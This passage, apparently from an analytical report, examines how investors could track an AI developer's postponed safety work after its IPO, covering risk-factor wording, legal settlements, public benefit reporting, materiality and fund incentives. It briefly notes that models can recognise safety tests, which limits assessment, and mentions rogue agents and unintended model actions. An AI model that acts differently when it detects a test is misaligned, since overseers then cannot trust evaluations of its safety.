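A warning can also mislead by describing something as possible when it has already happened. In 2023, a US appeals court let Facebook's shareholders sue over a statement that outsiders could misuse its users' data, because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A developer might face a similar claim if it warned that its filters could fail without mentioning that they already had. Anthropic did at least disclose its eleven months without filters in its August risk report, where investors could see it.

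Investors can learn more from changes in the wording than from the wording itself. The November amendment added a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This seems to be the threshold that METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed. Anthropic has listed safety projects that it plans to complete by that point, so anyone who compared the two versions learned that the company thought the deadline might be close. They still couldn't tell whether "imminently" meant days or months.

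### What reaches the accounts

An AI developer's past conduct is most likely to appear in its accounts through legal claims. Anthropic settled a class action by authors over its use of their books. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists the first payment as $450 million on 19 August 2026. The second is due by 25 September 2027, or sooner if Anthropic raises enough money in a way that meets the settlement's terms.

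The unpaid part of a settlement like this belongs on the balance sheet. Other copyright claims are harder to classify. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that courts have not yet authoritatively settled how copyright law applies to training AI.

None of this money pays for safety work. Under the accounting rules, investors have little reason to look in a developer's legal contingencies for a figure for unfinished safety work.

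Developers could disclose safety commitments the way they disclose computing commitments. A company generally doesn't record a purchase commitment as a liability until the supplier delivers, but it can still tell investors the amount. For example, a developer that signed a three-year contract for outside safety testing at $50 million a year could disclose a $150 million commitment and show how much remained each year. This wouldn't capture repairs by the developer's own staff, who do most of the work. The developer would also have to report the commitment on a separate line for anyone to notice it, because $150 million is less than 0.02% of $895 billion in computing commitments.

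### What Anthropic reports about the public benefit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law requires such companies to report on this at least every two years. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say this gives Anthropic wide leeway.

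Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page lists five goals, which the company calls pillars. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", so that people can develop and use powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm. The second is that safe practices become universal and legally enforced. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits widely.

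Most of the numbers in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describe useful things people did with Claude. Security workers used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used it to turn clinic registers into dashboards and noticed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. These are real benefits, but the first pillar requires different numbers. The 33,000 flaws were in other people's software. An investor would also want to know how many serious flaws Anthropic found in its own safeguards, how many it repaired, and how long the rest had been open.

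Chakravorti makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort instead of results.

### A second prospectus, for everyone else

Chakravorti's larger objection is to Anthropic's prospectus. It describes job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe as risks to the company, because a prospectus is meant to disclose the issuer's own risks. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about how its products could harm other people.

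The new statement would cover, among other subjects, what happens to workers who rely on AI. Chakravorti found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned overreliance once, in passing, and never mentioned the loss of skills. In the statement, the company would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti thinks shareholders need this information too, because Anthropic expects to make money from its customers' productivity gains, some of which may disappear once customers count the cost of proper checks.

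The proposal would cover harms that a company can leave out of its prospectus because their cost will never reach its shareholders. The Tufts and Oxfam register would also provide a starting list that Anthropic didn't write. But a Public Risk Statement could easily turn into another 70,000 words of warnings. To avoid that, the company would need to give each harm a measure, an owner and a date, and carry unresolved items forward each year.

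Enforcement would be difficult. In Delaware, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if they think directors have failed to balance the different interests, but the people the company harms have no such right. A voluntary statement would also add to the public remarks that Anthropic fears could be used against it in court. The company would probably be more open if the law required every developer to publish such a statement.

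### What an investor could put together today

Investors can already track at least six signs of postponed safety work using Anthropic's system cards, risk reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap, along with outside reviews.

| Sign | What it could signal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Goals past their deadline | Safety work is losing out to other work | Ambitious targets lead to more misses, and a company can drop a late goal |
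| The same problem in several system cards | Repairs aren't working, or nobody has tried them | A new test or new wording can make an old problem look new |
| Age of the latest test | The evidence may no longer fit the model or its uses | A recent test is weak evidence if the model recognises it |
| Incidents | Safeguards are failing in use | Better detection and heavier use both raise the count |
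| Disagreements with evaluators | The company's own conclusions may be too favourable | Evaluators who see less have less to disagree with |
| Changes to commitments | The company may expect to miss the old standard | Some changes correct a bad rule or make it stricter |

The first sign shows that a total can easily mislead. None of the roadmap's goals that were open on 19 October was overdue by early December, but that count leaves out the alignment goal that Anthropic retired unfinished. The next few weeks will be a better test, because four of the open goals are due between 15 December and 15 January.

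The age of a test matters less than what has changed since it was run. The evidence in Anthropic's August risk report was well over four months old by early December. That would be fine for a model that nobody had altered or put to new uses.

Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists the company's investigations of unintended model actions, including one from 9 October. Investors should compare the number of incidents a developer reports with how much its agents are used. If a developer reported 10 incidents one year and 20 the next, while its agents went from 1 million tasks to 4 million, the rate per task would have halved, but the public would have faced twice as many incidents. Investors need the rate to judge the quality of the safeguards and the total to judge the exposure.

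Changes to commitments are unusually easy to follow at Anthropic, because the company lists its policy changes near the front of its August risk report. It updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changed the dates its reports cover, its approach to redactions, and how it governs and reviews the reports. The number of changes doesn't show how much they matter, since a single looser threshold could matter more than all the other changes. A reader has to check whether each change postpones required work or drops the requirement.

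Spending is a seventh possible sign. Anthropic didn't disclose in its September draft how much it spent on safety research, according to The Straits Times, but said separately that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July. It has also proposed regular figures on how it allocates computing power, how well people oversee its agents, and how much of its research AI performs (*Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). A falling share wouldn't necessarily mean less computing power for safety. If the share fell from 6% to 3% while total research computing power tripled, safety researchers would have 50% more than before, but computing power for the rest of the company's research would have grown much faster.

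An investor could follow one weakness through several documents instead of combining these signs into a score. A good candidate is models' ability to recognise tests. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It listed the same problem as a limitation in the August risk report, but its roadmap has no dated goal for alignment. The investor needs all three public documents to learn that the problem is serious, that it affects the argument for safety, and that the public has no deadline by which to judge progress.

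### When a gap matters to shareholders

In the United States, the usual test for what companies must tell investors is whether a fact is "material". The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It added in 1988 that, for an event that may never happen, materiality depends on both the event's probability and its size. This resembles exposure, except that only harm to the company's investors counts.

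By that standard, many safety gaps look tiny. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16,956 million, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue, and a $20 million repair equals less than three hours.

A gap can have material consequences even when it is cheap to repair. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after its shares began trading. If the delayed model would have raised revenue by 5%, six weeks without it would cost about $390 million in sales at the third quarter's rate. A reasonable investor would probably want to know about a gap that could delay a release, ideally before buying the shares.

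Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of a figure, such as profit, is probably immaterial. The US regulator has warned them since 1999 not to rely on the percentage alone. A small error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a failure to comply with the law. Under a similar approach, the materiality of a safety gap would depend on whether it undermines a claim the company has made to customers or regulators, as well as on how much it costs to close. The missing filters would easily count as material, although switching them back on probably cost almost nothing.

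Materiality also depends on how a company groups its gaps. A hundred gaps might each be too small to mention, yet together they could delay several releases. A company that judged them one at a time could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

But if shareholders' money is the only concern, harm that never affects the company's finances is immaterial, however large it is. The EU's sustainability reporting rules add a second test, which requires the companies they cover to report important effects on people or the environment even if those effects don't threaten profits. Accountants call the use of both tests "double materiality", and it would suit a Public Risk Statement well.

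### Investors who own a bit of everything

Some investors have a financial reason to care about the harm a company does to others. Pension funds and index funds often own shares in thousands of companies, so when one company causes damage, they may lose money on their shares in the others. Some investors and legal scholars have made this argument about climate change for years, and it also applies to AI.

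Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping a repair. Skipping it leaves a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage to other companies, and courts would make the developer pay $2 billion of that. The table shows the expected result for the developer, for all other companies, and for a fund that owns 1% of each.

| | Developer | Other companies | Fund with 1% of everything |
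|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on the repair | +$50 million | $0 | +$0.5 million |
| Expected damage | −$20 million | −$180 million | −$2 million |
| Total | +$30 million | −$180 million | −$1.5 million |

The fund would want the developer to do the repair, but an investor with the same stake in the developer and no other shares would want it to skip the repair.

The argument has limits. If $15 billion of the damage fell on households instead of companies, the fund would break even and have no financial reason to object. Funds also own chipmakers and cloud companies that profit when AI develops quickly. And a fund that pays analysts to investigate safety gaps bears the whole cost while every other investor shares the benefit, so each investor has a reason to leave the work to others.

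Such funds also have little formal power at Anthropic. Its founders' company controls 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust elects most of the directors and is supposed to protect Anthropic's mission. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can't control everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

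The share price gives investors more influence, though they may use it to discourage caution. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic makes a decision that is good for safety but bad for profits, the price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Anthropic's 5,300 employees also hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity. Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company wouldn't bend to business pressure, and the six-week delay is consistent with that promise.

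Gadinis expects the listing to bring out more information, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. Investors could start by asking how many serious safety gaps are past their original deadlines and how old the oldest one is. Both figures would also help a regulator.
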